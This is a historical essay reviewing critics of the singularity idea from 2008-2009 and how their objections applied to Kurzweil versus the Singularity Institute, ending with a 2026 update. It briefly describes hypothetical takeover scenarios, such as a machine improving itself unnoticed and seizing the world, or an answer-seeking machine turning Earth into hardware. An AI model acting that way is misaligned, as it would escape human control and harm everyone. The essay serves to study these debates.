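Kurzweil's forecast also relied on robots small enough to work inside the body. Jones (2008), in *Rupturing The Nanotech Rapture*, traced this vision to the engineer K. Eric Drexler, who imagined building objects atom by atom with tiny, rigid gears and motors. The first problem is the number of atoms. Jones put a human cell at about 10^14 atoms and a pancreas at 80 billion cells or more, which makes 8 × 10^24 atoms. A single needle placing a million atoms a second would take about 250 billion years to place them all. Drexler's early solution was an "assembler"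 that would first copy itself. He and his colleagues later replaced it with a factory of countless tiny production lines.

Enthusiasts reasoned that since living cells build complicated things from molecules, machines made of diamond would do it better. Jones replied that conditions inside a cell are very different from those in which ordinary machines run. At that scale water behaves like thick molasses, fast-moving molecules bend and batter every part, and surfaces stick together. Rigid machines might work only in a cold vacuum, where he thought they would have almost no economic importance. He expected medical nanorobots to resemble biology more than machinery.

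Michael Anissimov, a transhumanist writer, replied under Jones's blog post that automated factories could pay for themselves even if they needed a vacuum and liquid helium. Jones answered that industrial processes needing either one were already "very, very painful and expensive". Neither gave figures. Jones also said he could see how someone might construct a singularity without this kind of nanotechnology, so his article does not affect the institute's argument.

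In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher Nordmann (2008) denied that technology was accelerating. His grandmother, born in the 1880s, lived to see electric light, cars, aircraft and antibiotics, and child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80% in her lifetime, whereas he, born in 1956, had seen mainly computers and the birth-control pill. He also argued that even real acceleration would not justify assuming that it would continue indefinitely. Moore's law had held partly because chipmakers adopted it as a plan and spent heavily to meet it, and they expected it to reach physical limits.

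One of his examples was a device for sending signals from the brain to a computer. Users sent 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits, or five letters, a minute in 2006, and enthusiasts projected that the device would be as fast as speech by 2020. Those two figures fit very different forecasts for 2020, from about 22 letters a minute with linear growth to about 180,000 with exponential growth. Nordmann objected that users had to concentrate hard to send each bit, a limit the projection left out.

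Nordmann argues effectively against Kurzweil's dates, but his claim about his own lifetime is more doubtful because it depends on which inventions one counts. In a 2009 comment on Nordmann's article, a reader called TomC responded with a long list of inventions that included medical scanners, satellites and the internet. More importantly, TomC argued that past acceleration is only supporting evidence for a singularity, and that the question is whether people can build a self-improving AI, which Nordmann had hardly discussed.

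### Brooks, Hanson and Vinge on the speed of change

In *I, Rodney Brooks, am a robot*, the roboticist Brooks (2008) addressed the speed of an intelligence explosion. He agreed that people are machines, so engineers can in principle build a machine with human-level intelligence and even consciousness. But he expected machines to become more intelligent gradually, generation by generation, under ordinary economic pressures, which would make the singularity a period rather than an event. He strongly suspected that human-level AI would not arrive before 2030. He wrote that it would need the object recognition of a two-year-old, the language of a four-year-old, the manual dexterity of a six-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old, and that getting there might take ten years or a hundred.

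Brooks described how machines improve while people design them, but Good's argument is about what happens once machines do the designing. Machines could reach that stage slowly and still improve quickly afterwards. To rule that out, Brooks would have had to show that each improvement leads to less than one more of similar size, and he did not try. If he was right that machines will reach that stage slowly, though, engineers would have more time to find and correct bad goals in weaker machines.

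He also told readers not to fear a takeover, because people would build the same technologies into their heads and bodies and stay ahead of the machines. This works only if people can adopt each advance as fast as the machines do. The electrodes Horgan described required surgery, while a computer can copy a better program in moments.

Hanson expected a sudden change but for a different reason from the institute's. In *Economics Of The Singularity* he treated history as a few long eras of steady growth with abrupt switches between them. The hunter-gatherer population doubled about every 250,000 years and the farming population about every 900, while the industrial economy doubles about every 15. Each switch made growth between 60 and 250 times faster. After another switch of that size, he wrote, the world economy would double in a week to a month. (His own ratios give slower figures. Fifteen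 years divided by 250 is about three weeks, and divided by 60 it is about three months.)

Hanson thought only a replacement for human labour could cause such a jump, since about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages. The replacement he had in mind was whole brain emulation, which involves scanning one person's brain in fine detail, modelling how each part turns input into output, and running the model on a computer. The first emulation might cost billions of dollars, but the millionth copy only thousands. Wages could then fall below what most people need to live on, although people who owned land or businesses would grow rich.

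Hanson's growth argument rests on two past switches, which is very little evidence for predicting a third. Koch and Tononi pointed out a problem for the emulation plan as well, since a complete wiring diagram of the roundworm had not produced a working model of the worm. Hanson's article does not answer this point. He saw no reason to think the remaining parts of neurons would be harder to model than those scientists had already modelled, and Koch and Tononi's article does not answer that claim.

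None of this requires machines smarter than people. Hanson briefly mentioned the intelligence explosion, including a version in which one machine improves itself unnoticed within a week and takes over the world. He called such scenarios "interesting but unlikely to come to pass anytime soon." He also thought that robots well integrated into the economy would be unlikely to exterminate people, just as nobody fears that right-handers will exterminate left-handers. This argument is more reassuring about copies of human minds than about an AI with goals unlike any person's.

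Vinge repeated that, barring catastrophe, he would be surprised if the singularity had not happened by 2030. In Ross's edition he gave five possible routes to it: people might build a superhuman AI, enhance their minds through computers, or improve their brains biologically, or a superhuman being might emerge from the internet and its users or from a worldwide network of tiny processors. He conceded to Nordmann that forecasting outright from trends invites embarrassment, but thought the trends made a singularity possible. He also conceded that if Brooks was right to question whether thought is computation at all, this could rule out the AI route. Allowing several routes makes Vinge's forecast harder to refute, but also leaves it less clear what would fulfil it.

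### The poll and the "Who's Who" chart

The magazine also polled prominent figures in technology and science. Asked when the singularity would occur, the psychologist Steven Pinker answered "Never, ever." He said that being able to imagine a future is no evidence for it, citing the domed cities and jet packs imagined in his childhood. Gordon Moore, after whom Moore's law is named, did not expect it "at least for a long time" and admitted that he did not know why he felt that way. He doubted that machines could match everything evolution had produced, including human fingers. Douglas Hofstadter, who studied computer models of thought, doubted it would happen in the next couple of centuries. The complexity theorist John Casti thought the idea was sound and only the timing was in question.

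Jeff Hawkins, the founder of Palm Computing, came closest to answering the institute. He said that intelligent machines would never set off a runaway by designing ever more intelligent machines, because intelligence depends on experience and training as well as design, and exponential growth always runs out of resources. The need for training is a real objection to a very fast explosion, since a new design might need time to learn. The resource argument is weaker, because Yudkowsky also expected physical limits, and the question is how far above human intelligence they lie. Hawkins expected machines to become more intelligent than people, perhaps quickly, so the institute's worry about their goals would still apply.

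A two-page chart by Paul Wallich, *Who's who in the singularity* (2008), sorted the main figures by their views. It marked the philosopher Nick Bostrom in green as a "true believer" who expected the singularity within 30 years, but also quoted him, correctly, as giving superintelligence less than a 50% chance by 2033. Both could be true, since 30 years from 2008 is 2038, but "true believer" is an odd label for someone with that estimate. Bostrom commented that the chart also credited him with a central argument he did not hold, that people would one day regret not having brought the singularity about sooner. Readers of his entry would have taken him for an enthusiast, but in the same comment he discussed how a machine built only to answer questions might turn the whole Earth into computer hardware to answer them better. Despite his objection, a post that Bostrom quoted called the chart the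 "one bright spot" in a "sad little attempt" at covering the subject.

### The rapture comparison

Zorpette and Horgan both compared the singularity to the rapture, the moment when, in some Protestant belief, the faithful rise to heaven. Horgan called the singularity "a religious rather than a scientific vision". Jones argued more fully in the discussion under *Coming soon (or not)*, where he preferred a comparison with the much older idea of the apocalypse. Historians had traced modern utopian movements such as communism to religious roots, and Kurzweil had written that evolution moves towards a conception of God. People have promised eternal life for centuries, so Jones wanted to know what was different this time. He was most suspicious of promises to halt ageing in time to save the people listening, particularly when they were potential donors.

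A commenter named Steven replied that religions have covered so many ideas that one can find a religious counterpart to any idea about exceeding human limits. He thought the comparison distracted people from the technical questions. Jones's history justifies extra suspicion of a forecast that comforts the forecaster, but it cannot settle whether a machine can improve its own design. It also fits the institute less well than it fits Kurzweil, because the ending is certain in the apocalypses Geraci described, whereas the institute thought the outcome depended on whether people solved an engineering problem.

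Steven also complained that many of the articles would improve if the authors replaced "the singularity" with "Ray Kurzweil's personal ideas". Anissimov added that most people who called themselves singularitarians rejected the spiritual side of Kurzweil's thinking. Jones answered that a mass-circulation magazine would naturally start from a best-selling author rather than "the website of a fringe organisation", and that if Kurzweil misrepresented the movement, its members should correct him. This is a fair defence of the editors' choice of target, but rebutting Kurzweil does not rebut people who disagree with him. Some readers did not see the difference. *The singularity*, a post on the blog Kottke.org, recommended the issue as being about "Kurzweil's idea".

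Hanson wrote that reading the whole issue saddened him because opponents rarely tried to clarify their disagreements and only Vinge responded directly to the others. The Kurzweil Library's announcement of the institute's October 2008 Summit listed both Horgan and Zorpette as speakers.

### The forecasts in late 2026

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* in November 2026. The paper reports each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. On METR's tasks, which are mostly software, the horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer and harder tasks, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. These figures measure ability and are not evidence that a model is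 conscious or that anyone can upload a mind, so they do not affect Horgan's case against uploading.

Several statements about machine ability in the special report have dated badly. Horgan quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as saying that computers could not tell cats from dogs without painstaking programming. Koch and Tononi wrote that no machine came close to describing a scene as a person can. AI models now easily tell cats from dogs and routinely describe pictures. Hanson guessed that copying the brain was the best chance of human-level machine intelligence within a century, but today's models were made by training on data, without scanning a brain.

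Brooks's predictions have held up better. Models have improved generation by generation, as he expected, and his date of 2030 has not yet arrived. Machines have made great progress on two of his four abilities, object recognition and language. METR's software tasks do not test manual dexterity, which Moore also had in mind. Brooks remains critical of work on humanoid robots, according to the Deccan Herald's *Robotics pioneer says the field has lost its way*. But a doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase each year, which leaves people much less time to adapt than the gradual change he described would. That pace does not prove an intelligence explosion either, because the trend alone does not show how much AI contributed to its successors and how much came from people and extra computing power.

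Pinker and Hofstadter were forecasting a singularity, so a long time horizon on software tasks does not refute them. Vinge's forecast runs to 2030.

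## Critics who debated the institute, and which objections applied to it

Several critics questioned Yudkowsky on Bloggingheads.tv, a website of filmed conversations between two people. Horgan interviewed him there in 2008, the year Horgan's IEEE Spectrum article appeared. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier also spoke with him that year, and Aaronson followed in 2009. Horgan's interview went badly. He explained in the introduction to a written interview, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* (2016), that he had assumed Yudkowsky was a disciple of Kurzweil.

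This time Horgan asked how the two men differed. Yudkowsky replied that nobody can use Moore's law to predict when AI will arrive, because AI is a software problem. He doubted that the first superhuman minds would come from people merging with machines. A century after the first cars, he said, engineers could barely begin to put a robotic exoskeleton on a horse, and a car would still be faster. He thought the world had changed more between 1930 and 1970 than between 1970 and 2010. The only threshold he cared about was when AI software becomes capable of strong self-improvement, and he knew of no graph of progress towards it.

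The most important difference was over whether things would turn out well. Yudkowsky said that outcomes are "not good by default" and that making them good would take hard work, which the people in charge might have no immediate incentive to do. He gave this list eight years after the failed interview, but he had stated some of it publicly in 2008, in a comment on Aaronson's essay *The Singularity Is Far*. There he wrote that Moore's law was useless for predicting when AI would arrive and that Kurzweil was an optimist who left certain issues out.

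### "Science Cult" and the reply to it

After the interview, Horgan kept the same target in *Science Cult* (Horgan, 2009), a Newsweek essay from May 2009 that described singularitarians as people who expect to upload themselves and live forever. He pointed out that the artificial cochlea was the only truly successful device for replacing a lost function of the nervous system. Hundreds of gene therapy trials had not produced one unqualified success. The annual US budget for cancer research had grown twentyfold since 1971, yet overall cancer death rates rose until the early 1990s and then fell only slightly. These are good reasons to doubt Kurzweil's promises about medicine, but they have no bearing on whether a program can improve itself.

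A year later, in Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*, Horgan wrote that all versions of the prediction "entail superintelligence and immortality". The institute's version entailed only superintelligence, which the institute warned could kill everyone. But the institute did not always distance itself from Kurzweil. In September 2009 its president, Vassar, sent rebuttals to a sceptical blog, Weird Things (2009), the first of which dealt mainly with a post about how Kurzweil and his partners made money from predictions.

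In 2016 Horgan asked why he was wrong to call the singularity an "escapist, pseudoscientific" fantasy. Yudkowsky answered that Horgan was trying to forecast facts "by psychoanalyzing people". Some people will be escapists whatever the truth about algorithms is, so finding escapists among the believers is weak evidence. If 40% of the people drawn to such an idea would be escapists whether it is true or false, meeting one doesn't change the odds that the idea is true. Horgan would have to show that false ideas of this kind attract more escapists than true ones do. A reader had made a related point in *Superlative Summary* (2007), on Dale Carrico's blog Amor Mundi, writing that a period of rapid feedback in self-improvement "just doesn't seem transcendental to me".

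For Yudkowsky the factual question was whether *k*, the multiplier in his chain reaction, is above 1, and he now gave Horgan some indirect evidence:

- In computer chess, investment in hardware and software did not bring diminishing returns once programs passed the human level.
- Mutations with very small benefits do not spread through a whole population, so changes to the brains of human ancestors must have kept paying off.
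- Human nerve fibres carry signals at about a millionth of the speed of light, and he saw no reason to think the brain's software was closer to perfect than its hardware.

This evidence suggests that intelligence can go well above the human level. It is weaker evidence about *k*, because neither the chess programs nor the brains redesigned themselves. People improved the programs, and natural selection improved the brains.

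Yudkowsky also told Horgan that the institute's work would be unnecessary if there were no intelligence explosion, if the methods people develop for controlling weaker AIs also worked on stronger ones, or if any sufficiently advanced AI were inevitably nice. A critic who gave good grounds for any of these, or who showed that the danger was too remote to work on yet, would have a real objection to the institute.

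### Hofstadter and Aaronson

Hofstadter spoke at the first Summit in 2006. He used his own cartoons to attack Kurzweil's prediction of uploading, according to an attendee's post on steve.blog, *Short Attention Span Theater*. He explained his reasons in *An Interview with Douglas R. Hofstadter* (Cohen and Nir-Buchbinder 2008), recorded in September 2007. He thought that Kurzweil was terrified of dying and that this had clouded his scientific judgement. He found it ironic that the plan required no understanding of the mind, since tiny robots would map a brain's wiring and a computer would run the map. He said a mind copied this way would go crazy alone, because it needs a complex world and other minds. Kurzweil expected virtual worlds to supply both, but Hofstadter thought that the wish behind this sounded like "Me, me, me!" and that the result would be the end of human life.

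Hofstadter did not rule out uploading in principle. In his theory, a soul is a pattern that can exist in different media. He guessed that Kurzweil's vision was at least centuries away, but said he did not know. If human-level AI was also that far off, the institute had little reason to hurry, but his other objections were to Kurzweil. Psybertron's *Ribo, Ribit, Robot, Rabbit, Reboot*, a blogger's summary of the Stanford talk, adds that Hofstadter was concerned that mainstream scientists were neither taking the core ideas seriously nor finding serious arguments against them. He later revised his view of AI, as the title of *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on Deep Learning and AI* indicates.

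Aaronson also started from Kurzweil's book, but more of his reasons apply to the institute. As a theorist, he was used to problems he could state perfectly but had no idea how to solve, and he had learned to look for easier questions that had to be answered first. He thought human-level AI had many such questions ahead of it. He had worked on AI as a student, and if forced to guess, he would have said human-level AI was many centuries or even millennia away. He added that the further away a goal is, the more likely people are to discover along the way that it was the wrong one.

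Aaronson also cited the Doomsday Argument. If humanity had billions of glorious years ahead, it would be surprising for us to live so near the start, so the future may be short. He treated this only as a check on optimism. The argument counts against Kurzweil's hopeful forecast but not against an institute that was warning of extinction.

Yudkowsky replied that Aaronson was confusing his ignorance of how to build AI with knowledge that it was far away. He wrote that powered flight and atomic energy had looked fifty years off or impossible both a hundred years and five years before they were achieved. This is a good answer to a confident guess that AI was millennia away, but it doesn't support a confident guess of decades either, as Yudkowsky accepted. Vassar added that he could think of only a few goals that people had reached through centuries of steady progress, and essentially none that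 had taken millennia.

Another commenter, Mitchell Porter, thought the institute did have a clear problem to work on. He summarised it as making sure that the first successful "seed AI" is a Friendly AI. A seed AI is a program that starts below human intelligence and modifies itself until it exceeds it. Porter wrote that if people were simply machines for maximising some measurable quantity, the goal could be stated mathematically right away. He conceded that human minds are presumably not built like that, which leaves the hard part of the problem unstated.

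Aaronson disputed that future minds would be as incomprehensible to people as people are to dogs. Computers are limited in what they can compute in principle, and beyond a fairly low threshold every machine can simulate every other, though perhaps slowly. He therefore thought a person could follow a mind running ten thousand times faster by replaying history in extreme slow motion. This is an argument against Vinge's event horizon, but it offers little protection against such a mind, because nobody would have time for the replay when the mind does a year's thinking in about 53 minutes.

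His strongest objection to the institute was that people probably could not yet do anything useful about the singularity. In the comments on *My diavlog with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he wrote that Yudkowsky's obsession would be sensible if the singularity were near and people's actions now had "even a fighting chance" of affecting it predictably, but he doubted both. He was content for a few people to work on the problem, as others should on asteroid collisions, so he objected less to the institute's existence than to its claim on everyone else's attention.

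### The AI researchers' panel

In 2008 the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) convened a panel on the long-term effects of AI research. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Bart Selman of Cornell University chaired it. *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Wallach and Allen, 2009) listed 25 members, none from the institute. One member was Sebastian Thrun, who had shown videos of the self-driving car Stanley at the first Summit. The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had discussed the risks of genetic engineering in 1975.

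John Markoff reported on the meeting in *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man*, published in The New York Times in July 2009. The headline was misleading, because Markoff wrote that the researchers generally discounted the possibility of "highly centralized superintelligences". They were more worried about criminals using AI, robots that kill without human control and job losses. Markoff explained the intelligence explosion correctly and credited the idea to Good. When he turned to the present day, he discussed Kurzweil and Singularity University but did not mention the institute. Horvitz told him that technologists were "replacing religion" with ideas that resembled the rapture.

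In August, Horvitz and Selman (2009) published the panel's interim findings in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. The members had reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion and expressed "overall skepticism" about that idea, a coming singularity and large-scale loss of control. They suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and directing attention to nearer problems, but they thought more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable. Some wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" better and to study how likely and how risky its different forms were.

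The panel of leading researchers was sceptical of the institute's own argument, but Horvitz and Selman did not explain why. They proposed sharing "the rationale for the overall comfort of scientists" but did not set it out. The closest they came was to remark that AI researchers found the pace of progress somewhat disappointing. That remark, like Brooks's forecast, concerns progress while people still design AI. Horvitz and Selman also associated utopia with Kurzweil and catastrophe with novels and films, so a reader would not have learned that anyone made a serious argument for the danger.

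The members did not all agree, either. David McAllester told the computer scientist Lance Fortnow that he expected an "AI chain reaction", in which a computer repeatedly builds a better version of itself. McAllester thought it could happen within a couple of decades and would certainly happen eventually. Fortnow, writing on his blog in July 2009, thought it never would, because people have a self-awareness and a kind of reasoning beyond any machine. He gave no argument for this, and a commenter compared him to nineteenth-century chemists who believed nobody could make organic compounds in a laboratory.

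Another of Fortnow's readers tried to prove that no machine can design one more intelligent than itself. The reader argued that if machine A can build machine B, A can also simulate B, so B cannot do anything that A could not. The reader saw that the proof fails once time matters. For example, people can build a computer that counts to billions, which no person could do in a lifetime.

Selman later wrote in a set of slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, that the panel's members had felt no great urgency and had found warnings from outside the field alarmist. Five years after the panel, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception was starting to work.

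### Hanson's "Singularity PR Dupes?"

Hanson knew the institute's argument better than any other critic discussed here. He and Yudkowsky debated it at length on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008, and they and colleagues later collected the posts as a book. Before the October 2009 Summit, where he was due to speak, Hanson wrote *Singularity PR Dupes?* on the same blog, separating eight controversial claims associated with the singularity. The last column of the table matches each claim to the ideas described earlier.

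| Claim | Hanson's answer | Whose idea |
|---|---|---|
| Progress is accelerating across many technologies | No | Kurzweil |
| Smarter-than-human machines are likely in a few decades | Later: in roughly half a century to two centuries, probably after brain emulations | Kurzweil and Vinge |
| They will bring rapid and dramatic social change | Yes, but emulations will bring it first | All three schools |
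| Nobody can foresee the change | No, social science can help | Vinge |
| One machine or small group will probably take over everything | Extremely unlikely | The institute |
| Its values will decide everything, and could change into anything | Values in the distant future are hard to constrain, but this scenario is extremely unlikely | The institute |
| Everything depends on giving such machines stable values that people like | Some people should work on it, but most futurists should study likelier scenarios | The institute |
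| Nobody should build them before knowing how to do that | No direct answer | The institute |

Hanson doubted that a takeover would happen because, in economic experience, one innovator rarely pulls far ahead of everyone else. He conceded that a few powerful insights into how minds work "could conceivably" let one team pull that far ahead. If he was right, a mistake in one machine's goals would do limited damage, and other machines could contain it. This would not help if many machines shared the flaw, which could happen if their makers copied the same design.

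Hanson also accused the organisers of using distinguished speakers to gain credibility. He wrote that most of them would talk about their usual subjects, and that only Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and Salamon would address the main controversies directly, all on the same side. He expected to be the only critic, and only on some points. He was relying on the programme and did not anticipate that Chalmers would discuss how to contain a self-improving AI. But Seeman's puzzlement at being invited is consistent with the accusation, as is the NZ Herald's assumption that the 2008 speakers shared Kurzweil's ideas.

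One commenter on Overcoming Bias, who wrote as an organiser, replied that association with high-status people was "necessary but not sufficient" to make an issue mainstream. The commenter thought that agreeing to speak implied little support for the claims, but did imply that the organisers deserved a hearing. Another commenter wanted more thoughtful academic critics at the Summit but doubted that many existed. A third was surprised that Hanson did not applaud, since raising the status of futurism helped his own career. Another thought that the range of opinion in the thread disproved the charge that the movement was a cult. Hanson had asked how common, effective and fair the strategy was, and after 66 comments he complained that nobody had answered.

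### Sorting the objections

| Objection | Who raised it | Applies to Kurzweil's forecast? | Applies to the institute's argument? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain science and medicine are too far behind for uploading or immortality | Horgan | Yes | No |
| The fear of death distorts the forecast | Hofstadter | Yes | Hardly, since it forecast possible extinction |
| Technology in general is not speeding up | Hanson, Aaronson | Yes | No |
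| Human-level AI is centuries away | Hofstadter, Aaronson | Yes | Yes, as a reason not to start yet |
| People think in ways that no computer can | Fortnow | Yes | Yes |
| Problems may get harder as fast as technology improves | A commenter on Hanson's post | Yes | Yes |
| An intelligence explosion is unlikely | The AAAI panel | Hardly, since his curves do not need one | Yes |
| One machine is unlikely to take over everything | Hanson | No | Yes |
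| Nobody can affect the outcome predictably so far ahead | Aaronson | Only slightly | Yes |

The objections that applied only to Kurzweil were the easiest to support with figures, because he made dated predictions about fields with a track record. The institute gave no date and described a machine that nobody had built, so its critics had to argue from general experience, as Hanson did, or report a professional judgement, as the panel did.

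### A new name and an old confusion

A commenter on Hanson's post asked whether the institute should rename itself after the intelligence explosion, and another reader thought everyone should drop the "dopey" word "singularity". The institute later dropped the word from its name, but gave a different reason. Singularity University acquired the Summit in December 2012, and the institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* announced that the institute would change its name "to reduce brand confusion". Most of the money from the sale would go into a fund for a Friendly AI team. The following month, MIRI (2013) announced its new name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and said it had agreed to the change as part of the deal.

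In the announcement by Singularity University, Muehlhauser acknowledged that the meaning of "singularity" had "broadened" since 2000. The institute had itself used the term "event horizon" in the first Summit's programme, which *Is the singularity near?* quoted, and was still using it in 2009. The change also suited the institute's plans. MIRI's *Welcome to Intelligence.org* (2013) described a recent shift from "movement-building" to technical research. Yudkowsky told Horgan in 2016 that he had stopped using "singularity" because it had become a "suitcase word" with incompatible meanings.

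Critics kept attributing Yudkowsky's views to his psychology. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the danger of superhuman AI. The New Statesman's review, *The guru of the AI apocalypse* (Watkins, 2025), had a subheading about "a very human obsession with death" and the fear of a "techno-deity".

Aaronson read a draft of the same book. In a blog post named after it, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he recalled that around 2008 he and most of his colleagues had found such worries "comically premature". He now thought that governments should be more cautious about AI and wished he had reached that view earlier. He was still unsure whether an AI's goals are independent of its abilities, and he suspected that practical bottlenecks would slow the book's fastest scenarios. He also stood by having asked Yudkowsky's supporters in 2008 what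 they wanted him to do, even if they were right. He added that one could argue Yudkowsky's warnings had helped to inspire the founding of DeepMind and OpenAI, and so hastened what Yudkowsky feared.

The confusion with Kurzweil came up again that year, when the New York Times reporter Cade Metz was writing a book about Yudkowsky's influence on the AI industry. Zack Davis published his correspondence with Metz in *Conversation among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor* (2025). In it, he objected to Metz's focus on the analogy with religion. Davis thought the analogy fitted Kurzweil much better, although he admitted he had made the same comparison himself at 17. He asked Metz to consider why Yudkowsky had become so influential and Kurzweil had not. His own answer was that Yudkowsky's writing about how to reason seemed credible to people who already worked in technology.

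Vassar put the contrast differently when he met Metz that October. He said that Kurzweil's predictions had proved right while Yudkowsky had become the famous one, and he guessed that apocalyptic warnings attract attention faster than accurate predictions do. Metz asked how Vassar could argue that "his" predictions had come true. Vassar asked if he meant Kurzweil's, and Metz said he meant Yudkowsky's.
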